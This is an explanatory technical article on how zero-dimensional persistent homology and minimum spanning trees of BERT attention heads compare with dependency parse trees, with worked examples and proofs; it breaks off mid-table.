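# Zero-dimensional persistence of attention graphs compared with dependency parse trees

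## Attention graphs, connected components and dependency trees

Modern language models use a type of neural network called a transformer, whose attention heads determine how much each word of a text draws on each other word. Each head turns a sentence into a network of words joined by links of different strengths, called attention weights. Zero-dimensional persistent homology, a technique from topology, summarises this network by adding the links one at a time, strongest first, and recording when separate pieces join. Linguists represent the same sentence as a dependency tree, a network in which every word except one is attached to another word that it depends on grammatically. Comparing the two networks can help show how much grammar the attention weights reflect.

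The comparison draws on two lines of work that began separately. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, extracted a tree from each attention head and checked it against a linguist's analysis, without using topology. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, applied persistent homology to attention, to their knowledge for the first time, to detect machine-written text. The two computations are closely related because the values at which the pieces of a graph join are the edge weights of a spanning tree.

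### What an attention head computes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token has a vector (a list of numbers) that the network updates layer by layer. An attention head multiplies token *i*'s vector by three learned matrices to get a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divides by the square root of the key's length *d*, and puts the scores through a function with the name softmax:

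$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Softmax makes every score positive and then rescales the results so that the weights for token *i* add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted average of all the value vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided the dot products before applying softmax because they suspected that large ones would make its gradients too small to learn from.

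The attention matrix is the table of these weights for one sentence, with a row for each token that does the attending and a column for each token that receives attention. Take the sentence "She saw the red bird". Leaving out "she" to keep the table small, and with invented numbers, one head's matrix might look like this:

| | saw | the | red | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **saw** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
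| **the** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| **red** | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| **bird** | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The rows of the matrix sum to 1 but the columns don't, and the matrix isn't symmetric. For example, "red" puts 0.80 of its attention on "bird", while "bird" puts only 0.40 on "red". The attention graph has a vertex for each token and two edges, one in each direction, between every two tokens, with the matrix entries as weights. Ordinary persistent homology requires a single number per pair, and a common choice is the larger of the two weights. Here that gives 0.80 for red–bird, 0.60 for the–red, 0.50 for saw–bird, 0.25 for the–bird, and 0.10 each for saw–the and saw–red. The diagonal entries, each token's attention to itself, aren't used.

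### Components and filtrations

Softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero, so every two tokens are linked and the complete graph has the same shape for all sentences of the same length. Ignoring links below a cut-off reveals structure that differs between sentences, but that structure depends on the cut-off. At 0.55 the example has two pieces, one containing "the", "red" and "bird" and the other only "saw", while at 0.45 it is a single piece. Each piece is a connected component, a set of vertices joined to one another by paths, with no edge leading out of the set.

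Kushnareva and colleagues cite this instability as the reason to use topology. They build a graph at every cut-off instead of choosing one. These graphs form a filtration, a sequence in which each graph contains the one before. The filtration for the four tokens above is as follows.

- Before any edge comes in there are four components, one per token.
- At 0.80, "red" and "bird" join. Three components remain.
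- At 0.60, "the" joins them by way of "red". Two remain.
- At 0.50, "saw" joins by way of "bird", and everything hangs together.
- At 0.25 the edge the–bird arrives, but its ends are already in the same component, so it closes a loop and joins nothing. The two edges at 0.10 do the same.

Perez and Reinauer (2022), in *The Topological BERT*, build their graphs up from bare vertices in this way. Kushnareva and colleagues give an example in the opposite direction, removing edges from the graph of a real attention head for the sentence "I love you", which has five tokens once the model adds its start and end markers. With weights below 0.2 left out, the graph has six edges, one component and two independent loops. Raising the cut-off splits it into two components with no loops, and removing all the edges leaves five isolated tokens. The joining values are the same in either direction.

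The H0 barcode records those values. Each component has a bar that starts at 0, because all the tokens are present from the beginning, and ends when the component merges into another. Distance along the bar is 1 minus attention, so a later merger gives a longer bar, and the three mergers in the example give bars of length 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. One component never merges into another, so its bar is infinite, and researchers usually set it aside. The edges that cause the mergers, red–bird, the–red and saw–bird, form the maximum spanning tree of the attention weights, which is also the minimum spanning tree (MST) of the distances.

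### Dependency trees and treebanks

In a dependency analysis, each word attaches to a head, the main word of the phrase it belongs to. This sense of "head" is unrelated to attention heads. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) describes how these attachments organise a sentence into a tree with the main predicate as its root. In "She saw the red bird", the root is "saw". "She" attaches to it as subject and "bird" as object, while "the" attaches to "bird" as determiner and "red" as adjectival modifier. Without direction and labels, the tree's four edges are she–saw, saw–bird, the–bird and red–bird.

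The invented attention head recovers two of the three dependency edges among its four words. It misses the–bird because "the" puts most of its weight on the word next to it, and the two words are already connected through "red" by the time the correct edge is considered. Real heads can go wrong in the same way, since a strong preference for neighbours produces a tree that is partly right for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

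A treebank is a collection of sentences with analyses of this kind, and a sentence's gold parse is the analysis that researchers use as the standard. The largest collection with a common scheme is Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project. It began with ten treebanks in January 2015 and had 339, in 186 languages, by November 2025 (Universal Dependencies, *Download UD treebanks*). The May 2026 release has about 2.3 million sentences (Zeman 2026, *Universal Dependencies 2.18*). UD uses the same 37 relation types for all languages, so a subject in Finnish has the same label as a subject in English.

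Studies of attention use much smaller samples. Htut and colleagues used English PUD, which has 1,000 sentences from news and Wikipedia, averaging about 21 words each, counting punctuation marks as words. According to Universal Dependencies' *UD English PUD*, Google supplied the original annotation under its own guidelines, Martin Popel converted it automatically to the UD scheme, and Sebastian Schuster, Siva Reddy and Christopher Manning then corrected the result by hand.

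The "gold" tree therefore depends partly on convention. UD makes content words the heads and attaches articles, prepositions and auxiliaries to them. Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* guidelines acknowledge that this choice conflicts with many versions of dependency grammar. A grammar that made the article the head of its phrase would attach "the" to "saw" and "bird" to "the", which would remove the edge saw–bird from the example. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) also describes many of the special relations, including those for coordination and punctuation, as technical devices for fitting flat structures into a tree. An attention head may therefore miss such an edge without missing any syntax.

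The conventions also differ between studies. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested attention heads on Wall Street Journal text annotated with Stanford Dependencies, an older scheme in which a preposition is the head of its object. For "sat in the tree", that scheme has the edge sat–in where UD has sat–tree. The paper's percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those of Htut and colleagues, regardless of which models each study ran.

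### Why BERT

Nearly all these studies use BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues built at Google and described in *BERT* (2018). The base model has 110 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads, 144 in all. The large model has 24 layers of 16 heads. Devlin and colleagues trained both on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, mainly by having them predict a random 15% of the tokens from the surrounding text. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They also trained the models to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text.

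Neither task involves a parse tree, so if a head lines up with the gold edges, the alignment arose as a by-product of predicting words, which makes the comparison interesting. Vaswani and colleagues had already remarked that many heads in the original transformer seemed to behave in ways related to sentence structure, though they based this on looking at examples.

Researchers have also concentrated on a 2018 model for practical reasons. Devlin and colleagues released the code and trained weights, so anyone can extract the attention matrices, and 144 heads are few enough to examine exhaustively. BERT's attention also runs in both directions, so each pair of tokens has two nonzero weights. In GPT-type models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "the" could put no weight on "bird", and half of the off-diagonal entries would be zero. The larger of the two weights would then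 always be the one from the later word to the earlier word.

The survey *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) covers a number of studies of individual attention heads in BERT, several of which found heads that seem to specialise in particular syntactic relations. Testing whether a topologically interesting head is also a syntactic one requires topological and syntactic measurements of the same network, and both exist for BERT. However, a head's number identifies it only within a single trained model, and the studies used different versions of BERT. Htut and colleagues analysed the large version, which has 384 heads, while Clark and colleagues and the two topology papers used the base version. How far any of the results carry over to today's much larger, mostly left-to-right models is a separate question.

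### Two trees with the same number of edges

On *n* words, the tree from topology and the tree from grammar both have *n* − 1 edges. In the filtration there are *n* components at the start and one at the end, and each merger reduces the count by exactly one, so *n* − 1 edges do the merging. In the parse every word except the root has exactly one head word, which again makes *n* − 1. (This assumes that the tokens are the words. BERT splits some words into pieces and adds its markers, so in practice researchers have to reconcile the two lists first.)

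Equal edge counts are not evidence that the trees are similar, because every tree on *n* vertices has *n* − 1 edges. By Cayley's formula, there are *n* to the power *n* − 2 such trees, so five words admit 125. By symmetry, each of the ten possible edges occurs in 50 of them. A tree drawn at random therefore contains each gold edge of "She saw the red bird" with probability two fifths, and gets 1.6 of the four right on average. In general the probability is 2/*n*, which is a little under a tenth for sentences as long as those in English PUD. Linking each word to the next does better than chance in this example, giving she–saw, saw–the, the–red and red–bird, half of which are correct. A useful comparison has to test which edges the trees share, and whether they share more than a crude word-order rule would give, so the studies report the proportion of gold edges recovered alongside a baseline.

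Besides asking whether the trees inside BERT's heads resemble parses, we can ask whether the heads with informative topology are the syntactic ones. Perez and Reinauer found that a classifier using topological features kept its performance when they cut the number of heads from 144 to as few as ten. Clark and colleagues had earlier used a different method to identify heads that link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners. One might expect the two sets of heads to overlap.

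There is reason to doubt this, though, because a barcode contains only the lengths of the bars, not which words the edges joined. If we swap "the" and "bird" in both the rows and columns of the example matrix, the bars are still 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50, but the tree now consists of red–the, red–bird and saw–the, with one gold edge instead of two. The features that make a head useful to a topological classifier could therefore be identical in a head whose tree closely matches the dependency parse and one whose tree mostly doesn't, so if the lists do overlap, the reason must be how BERT's attention behaves in practice.

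## Computing a head's barcode and minimum spanning tree

Computing the lengths of the bars also finds the edges that end them. These edges form a tree with words at its vertices, which can be compared with a parse tree. The steps for one head and one sentence of *n* tokens are as follows.

1. Symmetrise the attention matrix. For each pair of tokens, replace the two weights with a single one, either the larger or the mean. Ignore the diagonal.
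2. Subtract each weight from 1 to get a distance.
3. List all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in order of distance, shortest first.
4. Start with every token as a component of its own and go down the list. If the two tokens of a pair are in different components, keep the edge, merge the components and record the distance. If they are already in the same component, discard the edge.
5. Stop after *n* − 1 merges, when all the tokens are connected.

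The distances from step 4 are the finite bars of the H0 barcode, and the edges from that step form the minimum spanning tree. Steps 3 to 5 are Kruskal's algorithm, from *On the shortest spanning subtree of a graph* (Kruskal, 1956).

Step 4 needs a quick way to tell whether two tokens are already connected, usually a data structure called union-find. Each token points to another token in its component, except for one representative, which points to itself. Following the pointers from any token leads to its representative, and two tokens are connected exactly when they have the same representative. To merge two components, the program makes one representative point to the other. The chains of pointers stay short if the smaller component always attaches to the larger and each look-up makes every token it passes point directly to the representative.

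### A worked example

This example reuses "She saw the red bird", now with all five words, no special tokens, and new invented weights that are already symmetrised. The pairs she–the, she–red, she–bird and saw–red each have weight 0.05.

| Edge | Attention | Distance | Result | Components left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she–saw | 0.60 | 0.40 | "she" and "saw" merge | 4 |
| the–bird | 0.50 | 0.50 | "the" and "bird" merge | 3 |
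| red–bird | 0.45 | 0.55 | "red" joins "the" and "bird" | 2 |
| saw–the | 0.35 | 0.65 | the two groups merge | 1 |
| saw–bird | 0.30 | 0.70 | closes a loop | 1 |
| the–red | 0.20 | 0.80 | closes a loop | 1 |
| four other pairs | 0.05 | 0.95 | close loops | 1 |

The tree consists of she–saw, the–bird, red–bird and saw–the, and the bars have lengths 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65. Three of the four edges are also in the dependency tree. The fourth dependency edge, saw–bird, comes fifth in the list, by which time "saw" and "bird" are already connected through "the". (The ten weights add up to 2.60, so they must be the larger of each pair of directed weights. Means taken from five rows that each sum to 1 could add up to 2.50 at most.)

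Researchers rarely use the whole list of bars. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, summarise it by the sum of the lengths, H0S, and their average, H0M. Here the H0 sum is 2.10 and the H0 mean is 2.10/4 = 0.525. Both can be read off the tree. If *M* is the total attention on its edges, then

$$H_0S = (n-1) - M, \qquad H_0M = 1 - \frac{M}{n-1}$$

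The example has *M* = 1.90, so the sum is 4 − 1.90. A low H0 sum therefore means a heavy tree, one with a lot of attention on its edges. Kushnareva and colleagues, who cut their texts off at 128 tokens, give the sum as 128 − *M*. The 127 finite bars add up to 127 − *M*, so their formula is right only if the infinite bar is given length 1. The extra 1 is the same for every text of that length, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them.

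### Why the bars are the tree's edge lengths

The equivalence between the barcode and the tree has two parts. First, the *n* − 1 finite death values are the edge distances of a minimum spanning tree. Second, when ties allow several minimum spanning trees, all of them have the same list of distances, including repeats. Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *Fibers of point cloud persistence*, describe this as a well-known fact for which they could find no detailed proof in the literature, so they wrote one. The proof below uses their method for the second part and a shorter argument for the first, from You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*

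Suppose we add the edges to a graph one at a time in sorted order, and build a second graph from only the edges that Kruskal's algorithm keeps. Both graphs start as *n* isolated tokens, so they have the same components. If the next edge lies within a component, the algorithm discards it and neither graph's components change. If the edge links two components, the algorithm keeps it and those components merge in both graphs. The two graphs therefore have the same components at every stage, and an edge ends a bar exactly when Kruskal's algorithm keeps it, which happens *n* − 1 times, once for each merger.

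It remains to show that no spanning tree is shorter than Kruskal's. Choose any distance *t*, and let *c*(*t*) be the number of components in the graph that contains all edges up to length *t*. Each edge in a set without loops reduces the number of components by one, so a spanning tree can have at most *n* − *c*(*t*) edges of length *t* or less. Kruskal's tree has exactly that many, because its edges up to length *t* already connect everything that any edges up to length *t* could connect. At every cut-off, then, Kruskal's tree has at least as many short edges as any other spanning tree. If we sort the edge lengths of Kruskal's tree as *w*, and those of any other spanning tree as *w*′, this means

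$$w_i \le w'_i \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n-1$$

Adding up the inequalities shows that Kruskal's tree has the smallest possible total. If the other tree has the same total, none of the inequalities can be strict, so the two lists are identical.

The edge-by-edge inequality is stronger than a statement about totals. For example, it implies that the tree with the largest sum of attention weights also has the largest product, so multiplying the weights like probabilities gives the same tree.

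Beers and colleagues proved the result for points in Euclidean space, using a filtration that grows a ball around each point. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centres, so the bars are half as long as the tree's edges. *Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) gives both conventions, and studies of attention use the full length. Attention distances aren't Euclidean and needn't satisfy the triangle inequality. In the four-token matrix of the previous section, "the" is 0.40 from "red" and "red" is 0.20 from "bird", yet "the" is 0.75 from "bird". AlMarri (2026) points out in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability* that the filtration doesn't need the inequality. The proof above uses only the order of the edges, so it holds for any symmetric table of weights.

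Ties between edge weights don't affect the barcode, but they can change the minimum spanning tree. Suppose that saw–bird had weight 0.35 in the example, the same as saw–the. Either edge could then make the last merger. The bars would be 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65 either way, but the tree with saw–the has three of the four dependency edges and the tree with saw–bird has all four. Any comparison with a parse therefore needs a rule for ties, and You and colleagues choose the lowest-numbered item among equals, starting from the first. If a head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, every spanning tree would be a minimum spanning tree, and this rule would select a star centred on the first token. In the example, that star would be centred on "she" and contain one dependency edge, which would come from the tie rule rather than the head's attention.

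### The same numbers in cluster analysis

Statisticians had a version of this result long before topologists did. Single-linkage clustering joins every pair of items whose distance is at most some level *r*, so groups merge as *r* increases. In *Minimum Spanning Trees and Single Linkage Cluster Analysis* (1969), Gower and Ross showed that the minimum spanning tree contains all the information needed to find these groups, because deleting every tree edge longer than *r* leaves exactly the clusters at level *r*.

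The clusters at level *r* are by definition the components of the filtration at *r*, so the levels at which clusters merge are the death values. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, give a formula for the level at which any two items *x* and *y* first share a cluster. For each path from *x* to *y*, find the longest step, and then take the path whose longest step is shortest:

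$$u(x,y) = \min_{\text{paths from } x \text{ to } y} \; \max_{\text{steps } (a,b)} \; d(a,b)$$

In the example, the direct distance between "she" and "red" is 0.95, but they join at 0.65 because the path she–saw–the–bird–red has no step longer than that. The minimum spanning tree always contains a path between any two words whose longest step is as short as possible.

*A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) describes persistent homology as a generalisation of clustering for this reason. The H0 part is single linkage, to which persistent homology adds loops and higher-dimensional holes. H0 therefore shares a known weakness of single linkage. Gower and Ross noted that the method can produce long, straggling clusters in which two members are farther apart than either is from some item in another cluster. Similarly, a chain of words with fairly strong links joins "She"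 and "red" in one component, though the head puts almost no attention between the two.

### How much work it takes

For a sentence of *n* tokens, Kruskal's algorithm sorts about *n*²/2 pairs, which takes time proportional to *n*² log *n*. The union-find operations add little time.

Prim's algorithm, from 1957, doesn't need to sort the distances. It starts at any token and grows a single tree, adding at each step whichever outside token is closest to a token already in the tree. According to Gower and Ross, Prim wanted to find the least telephone line that would connect 49 cities. Their version uses three lists to record whether each point is in the tree, which tree point is nearest to it, and how far away that is. After adding a point, the program checks whether any outside point is closer to the new point than to its current nearest tree point. There are *n* − 1 rounds with fewer than *n*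 checks each, so the total time is proportional to *n*². Gower and Ross preferred this algorithm because it was faster and used each distance only once, so their computer didn't have to store the whole table.

A text of 128 tokens has 8,128 token pairs. Sorting them takes roughly 100,000 comparisons, while Prim's algorithm takes at most about 16,000 steps. Either is quick on a modern computer, even for 144 heads. Kushnareva and colleagues point out that the time needed to compute the H0 features grows in proportion to the number of edges, which is no faster than the growth in the time BERT needs to compute the attention weights.

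Prim's and Kruskal's algorithms find the edges in different orders. Starting from "red" in the example, Prim's algorithm adds red–bird, the–bird, saw–the and she–saw, with distances 0.55, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.40. The list of bars is the same, but the partial tree isn't a stage of the filtration, since "she" and "saw" should have merged first. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) describes Kruskal's sorted-edge procedure but calls it Prim's algorithm, which doesn't affect the bar lengths. AlMarri compared separate implementations of the two algorithms on 140 artificial matrices of 2 to 64 tokens, and the death values agreed exactly.

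Software for persistent homology can produce the barcode without either algorithm. Kushnareva et al. and Cherniavskii et al. both used Ripser++, which also computes loops. It fills in a triangle wherever three tokens are all linked, but this can't affect H0 because the corners of the triangle are already in one component.

Another approach is to count components at a few cut-offs. Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022), in *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, keep an edge if the larger of the attention weights in its two directions reaches the cut-off. They note that the counts at all possible cut-offs are enough to recover the barcode, since the number of components at any point is the number of bars that haven't yet ended. They used six cut-offs, which give less detail than the full barcode. With cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.25 in the example, the counts are three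 and one. Two bars therefore have length 0.50 or less and two more end between 0.50 and 0.75, but we can't tell where within those ranges.

### What the bar lengths leave out

Swapping two words in the earlier four-token matrix changed the tree's edges but not the bars. The bars don't determine the tree's shape either. For five words, any of the 125 possible trees has bars of 0.40, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65 if its four edges have weights of 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35, in any order, and the other six pairs each have a weight of 0.05. These trees include the chain that links each word to the next and the star that links "bird" to the other four words, which contains three of the four dependency edges. They also include the dependency tree itself and trees with no dependency edges, such as bird–she, she–the, she–red and the–saw.

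Cherniavskii and colleagues show two BERT heads processing the sentence "There is snowing today." The head in layer 1 attends mainly to the next token, and its maximum spanning tree is a chain. The head in layer 9 attends mainly to the end marker [SEP], and its tree is a star. Their barcodes look different, but any difference in the H0 bars comes from the weights of the links and not from the shape of the tree, because a chain and a star with the same weights have the same bars.

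In a head in layer 9 of BERT, Kushnareva and colleagues found that the H0 sum tended to be smaller for human-written text than for text from GPT-2, an early language model. They took this to mean that BERT focuses more on sentence structure, or on the "skeleton" that the tree provides, when the text is human-written. For texts with the same number of tokens, a smaller sum does show that the tree's edges have more attention on them. But whether those edges follow the structure of the sentence depends on which words they connect, and that can't be determined from the sum.

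Recording which words belong to each component at each stage, as a clustering diagram does, would still not be enough to identify the edges that join the components. In the tied version of the example, the last merger joins the group "she" and "saw" to the group "the", "red" and "bird", whichever edge makes it. The groups therefore don't show which word in the second group attaches to "saw", which a linguist would want to know.

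The opposite case, in which the tree stays the same and the bars change, is just as easy to produce. Kruskal's algorithm uses the weights only to put the edges in order. Gower and Ross observed that any transformation that preserves the order of the distances therefore preserves the tree, which they considered a great advantage when the scale of the distances is arbitrary. Here are three scales for the example:

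| Distance | she–saw | the–bird | red–bird | saw–the | H0 sum | H0 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − attention | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 2.10 | 0.525 |
| 1 − attention squared | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 3.07 | 0.766 |
| minus the natural logarithm of attention | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 3.05 | 0.763 |

Using 1 minus attention is a convention, so the bar lengths depend partly on that choice, but the tree is the same in all three rows.

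The transformation must apply to the whole table of symmetrised weights. Doubling all of a head's query–key scores, for example, squares every attention weight and then rescales each row to sum to 1, which can change the order of weights in different rows. If one token's weights are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, its largest weight rises only to 0.51, while a token with weights 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 ends up with a largest weight of 0.57. A head that became sharper in this way during training could end up with a different tree even if the order of weights within each row stayed the same.

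The barcode has the advantage over the tree of being stable. If no attention weight changes by more than 0.01, no bar changes by more than 0.01. Carlsson and Mémoli proved a general form of this for single linkage, which also covers comparisons between data sets with different points. The tree has no such guarantee. In the example, if the weight of saw–bird rises from 0.34 to 0.36, it overtakes saw–the at 0.35. The longest bar shrinks by only 0.01, but the tree goes from three dependency edges to four. When two edges have such similar weights, the difference between a good match and a perfect one may be noise, so it makes sense to compare trees over many sentences.

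Bar lengths alone can't be compared with a parse, but the labelled tree can, since the tree and the parse are both lists of *n* − 1 pairs of words. You and colleagues use the labelled tree in this way for a different purpose, to test whether neural networks trained separately on images and text organise the same items similarly. They call their measure H0 skeleton overlap. For two trees *T* and *T*′ on the same items, it is the proportion of edges that they share:

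$$\frac{|T \cap T'|}{n-1}$$

They also tested a stricter version, in which a shared edge counts for less if its length differs between the two networks. Using 1,024 image–text pairs from Wikipedia and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, they found that the overlap generally rose with model capacity, even after they corrected for chance agreement. Requiring the lengths to match more closely weakened the agreement and flattened the trend. This result concerns representations of whole images and texts, not attention between words, but it shows that networks can share edges whose lengths differ. Only the version without lengths makes sense for a dependency tree.

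### Sentence length and the direction of attention

AlMarri (2026) summarised the barcode of each of BERT-base's 144 heads with ten numbers: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, sum and five quantiles of the bar lengths, and an entropy that measures how evenly the total length is divided among the bars. AlMarri used the resulting 1,440 features per sentence to predict whether sentences are grammatically acceptable.

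The first is that the features contain the length of the sentence. There are *n* − 1 finite bars, so the H0 mean is the H0 sum divided by *n* − 1. Rearranging gives

$$n = 1 + \frac{H_0S}{H_0M}$$

as long as the sum isn't zero. In the example, 1 + 2.10/0.525 = 5. Standardising the features before training, as AlMarri did, doesn't remove this information, because anyone who knows the scaling can reverse it. However, a linear classifier adds up its inputs with fixed weights and can't divide one by another, so the formula doesn't show that such a classifier makes use of the length.

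A linear classifier could also estimate sentence length, less exactly, from either the H0 sum or the H0 mean alone, because each tends to vary with length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over *n* tokens, every weight is 1/*n* and every bar has length 1 − 1/*n*. Going from five tokens to ten then raises the H0 sum from 3.2 to 8.1, and the H0 mean from 0.80 to 0.90. Taking the mean only partly corrects for length, because each token's attention has to add up to 1 and is spread more thinly as the sentence grows. Comparing sentences with equal numbers of tokens avoids the problem.

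AlMarri's second observation is about direction, and it applies when the symmetrised weight is the mean of the two directed weights. Let *P* be an attention matrix and let *K* be a table of changes to it. Suppose that whatever *K* adds to the attention from *i* to *j*, it takes away from the attention from *j* to *i*, that the changes in each row cancel out, and that no weight becomes negative. Then *P* + *K* is a valid attention matrix, since its rows still sum to 1. The mean for each pair is also unchanged:

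$$\frac{(P_{ij} + K_{ij}) + (P_{ji} + K_{ji})}{2} = \frac{P_{ij} + P_{ji}}{2} \qquad \text{because } K_{ji} = -K_{ij}$$

So *P* and *P* + *K* have the same distances and barcode. Because they also have the same tree, keeping the labels doesn't help here.

For three tokens, AlMarri starts with a matrix in which every weight is 1/3 and adds a circular flow of size ε, where ε is less than 1/3:

$$K = \varepsilon \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

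With ε = 0.2, the first token puts 0.53 of its attention on the second and 0.13 on the third. The second token favours the third in the same way, and the third favours the first. Attention now runs around a circle where before it was uniform, yet the mean for every pair is still 1/3 and both bars still have length 2/3. A direct measure of asymmetry, the average difference between the weights in the two directions, rises from 0 to 4ε/3, or about 0.27. (Using the larger weight would shorten both bars to 0.47, but reversing the circle would leave them at 0.47.)

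The number of independent flows of this kind grows quadratically with sentence length. For *n* tokens, a table of changes that are equal and opposite in the two directions has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 free entries. Requiring every row to sum to zero removes *n* − 1 of them, leaving (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2. That is one for three tokens, six for five and 190 for twenty-one.

If self-attention can also change, the entries in each row of *K* no longer need to sum to zero, because the diagonal can make up the difference without affecting any distance. Suppose that "the" puts 0.50 of its attention on "bird" and "bird" puts 0.10 on "the". If we swap these weights and adjust each word's self-attention so that its row still sums to 1, their mean stays at 0.30. The barcode and the tree are therefore the same whether the article attends to its noun or the noun to its article, whereas a dependency parse makes "bird"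 the head and "the" its dependent.

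## Choosing tokens, symmetrisation and direction

The invented matrices so far had rows and columns only for words. BERT adds a [CLS] token at the start of its input and a [SEP] token at the end, and both have a row and a column in every attention matrix. Topological studies usually keep these tokens. Kushnareva and colleagues did, which is why "I love you" has five vertices in their example, and so did Cherniavskii and colleagues. Studies that compare attention with parses remove them. Htut and colleagues deleted both tokens to focus on attention between words, as did Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) for a multilingual BERT in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*. The two kinds of study therefore often describe different trees for the same head.

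The difference matters because so much attention goes to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long and each with two [SEP] tokens. In layers 6 to 10, those two tokens got more than half of BERT's attention, compared with the 1/64 they would get if it were spread evenly.

### When [SEP] turns the tree into a star

Suppose the symmetrised weight is the larger of the two directed weights, and every token other than [SEP], even [CLS], puts more than 1/2 of its attention on [SEP]. Every link to [SEP] then has a weight above 1/2. These tokens each have less than 1/2 of their attention left, so no link between two of them can reach 1/2. The links to [SEP] enter the filtration first and connect every token, so the minimum spanning tree is a star centred on [SEP].

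The mean requires a larger share. Let $a_i$ be the attention that token *i* puts on [SEP]. The link from *i* to [SEP] is weakest when [SEP] gives nothing back, and the link between *i* and *j* is strongest when the two tokens spend all their remaining attention on each other:

$$\frac{a_i + A_{\text{SEP},i}}{2} \ge \frac{a_i}{2}, \qquad \frac{A_{ij} + A_{ji}}{2} \le \frac{(1 - a_i) + (1 - a_j)}{2}$$

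If every share is above 2/3, the first quantity is more than 1/3 and the second is less than 1/3, so the tree is again a star. Neither threshold can be lowered without further assumptions. Under the maximum, two words link directly if each gives 0.49 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.51 to the other word. Under the mean, they link directly if each gives 0.65 to [SEP] and 0.35 to the other word, and [SEP] gives neither any attention. This worst case is plausible, because Clark and colleagues found that [SEP] tokens put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other.

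For example, leaving out [CLS] for simplicity, let five words give [SEP] 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 of their attention, and let [SEP] give each of them less than it receives. Under the maximum, the death values are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The strongest possible link between two words has weight 0.30 and distance 0.70. All the words are already connected through [SEP] by distance 0.30, so the tree has no word–word edge. The H0 sum is 1.00, the total attention that the five words don't put on [SEP]. The barcode of such a head is one column of its attention matrix, subtracted from 1 and sorted, so it contains no information about how the words relate to each other.

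Meeting the thresholds guarantees a star, but a star can also form below them if the weakest link to [SEP] is stronger than the strongest link between any two other tokens. For example, the tree is still a star if every word has an attention weight of 0.30 on [SEP] and the rest of its attention is spread thinly over a long sentence.

Although the average is above one half, some words in some heads give [SEP] less attention. In the tenth head of layer 8, Clark and colleagues found that direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. In an idealised version for "She saw the red bird", "bird" puts 0.80 of its attention on "saw" and the other four words each put 0.90 on [SEP]. The full tree has four links to [SEP] and the edge saw–bird, which is a dependency edge. Without [SEP], the tree still contains saw–bird but needs three more edges, and these depend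 on the remaining tenth of the other words' attention.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op" that a head uses when its function doesn't apply to a word. They found that [SEP] itself attends almost entirely to [SEP] tokens, whereas it should attend broadly if it were collecting information about the whole passage. They also estimated that from layer 5 onwards, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, small changes in that attention would have very little effect on BERT's predictions. If they are right, removing [SEP] replaces "no link" with whatever weak links are left. A parse comparison can't avoid this because it needs a tree on the words.

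### Which edges survive the removal

If no two weights are equal, every word–word edge of the full tree is also in the words-only tree. Kruskal's algorithm discards an edge only when stronger edges already form a path between its ends. Deleting [CLS] and [SEP] can only remove such paths, so the algorithm still keeps every word–word edge it kept before.

The words-only tree can contain edges that the full tree lacks. For example, if the full tree is a star centred on [SEP], it has no word–word edges, while the words-only tree always has *n* − 1. In general, if deleting the special tokens breaks the full tree into *k* pieces, the words-only tree keeps all the edges inside the pieces and adds *k* − 1 edges to join them. For any head and any parse, the words-only tree therefore contains at least as many dependency edges as the full tree. Removing the special tokens never lowers a head's raw score,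 although some of the gain may come from weak links that happen to match the parse.

This guarantee assumes that the remaining weights stay as they were. After the deletion, the rows no longer sum to 1, and dividing each row by its new total can change the order of the edges. Take three words with these weights:

| | the | red | bird | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
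| **red** | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
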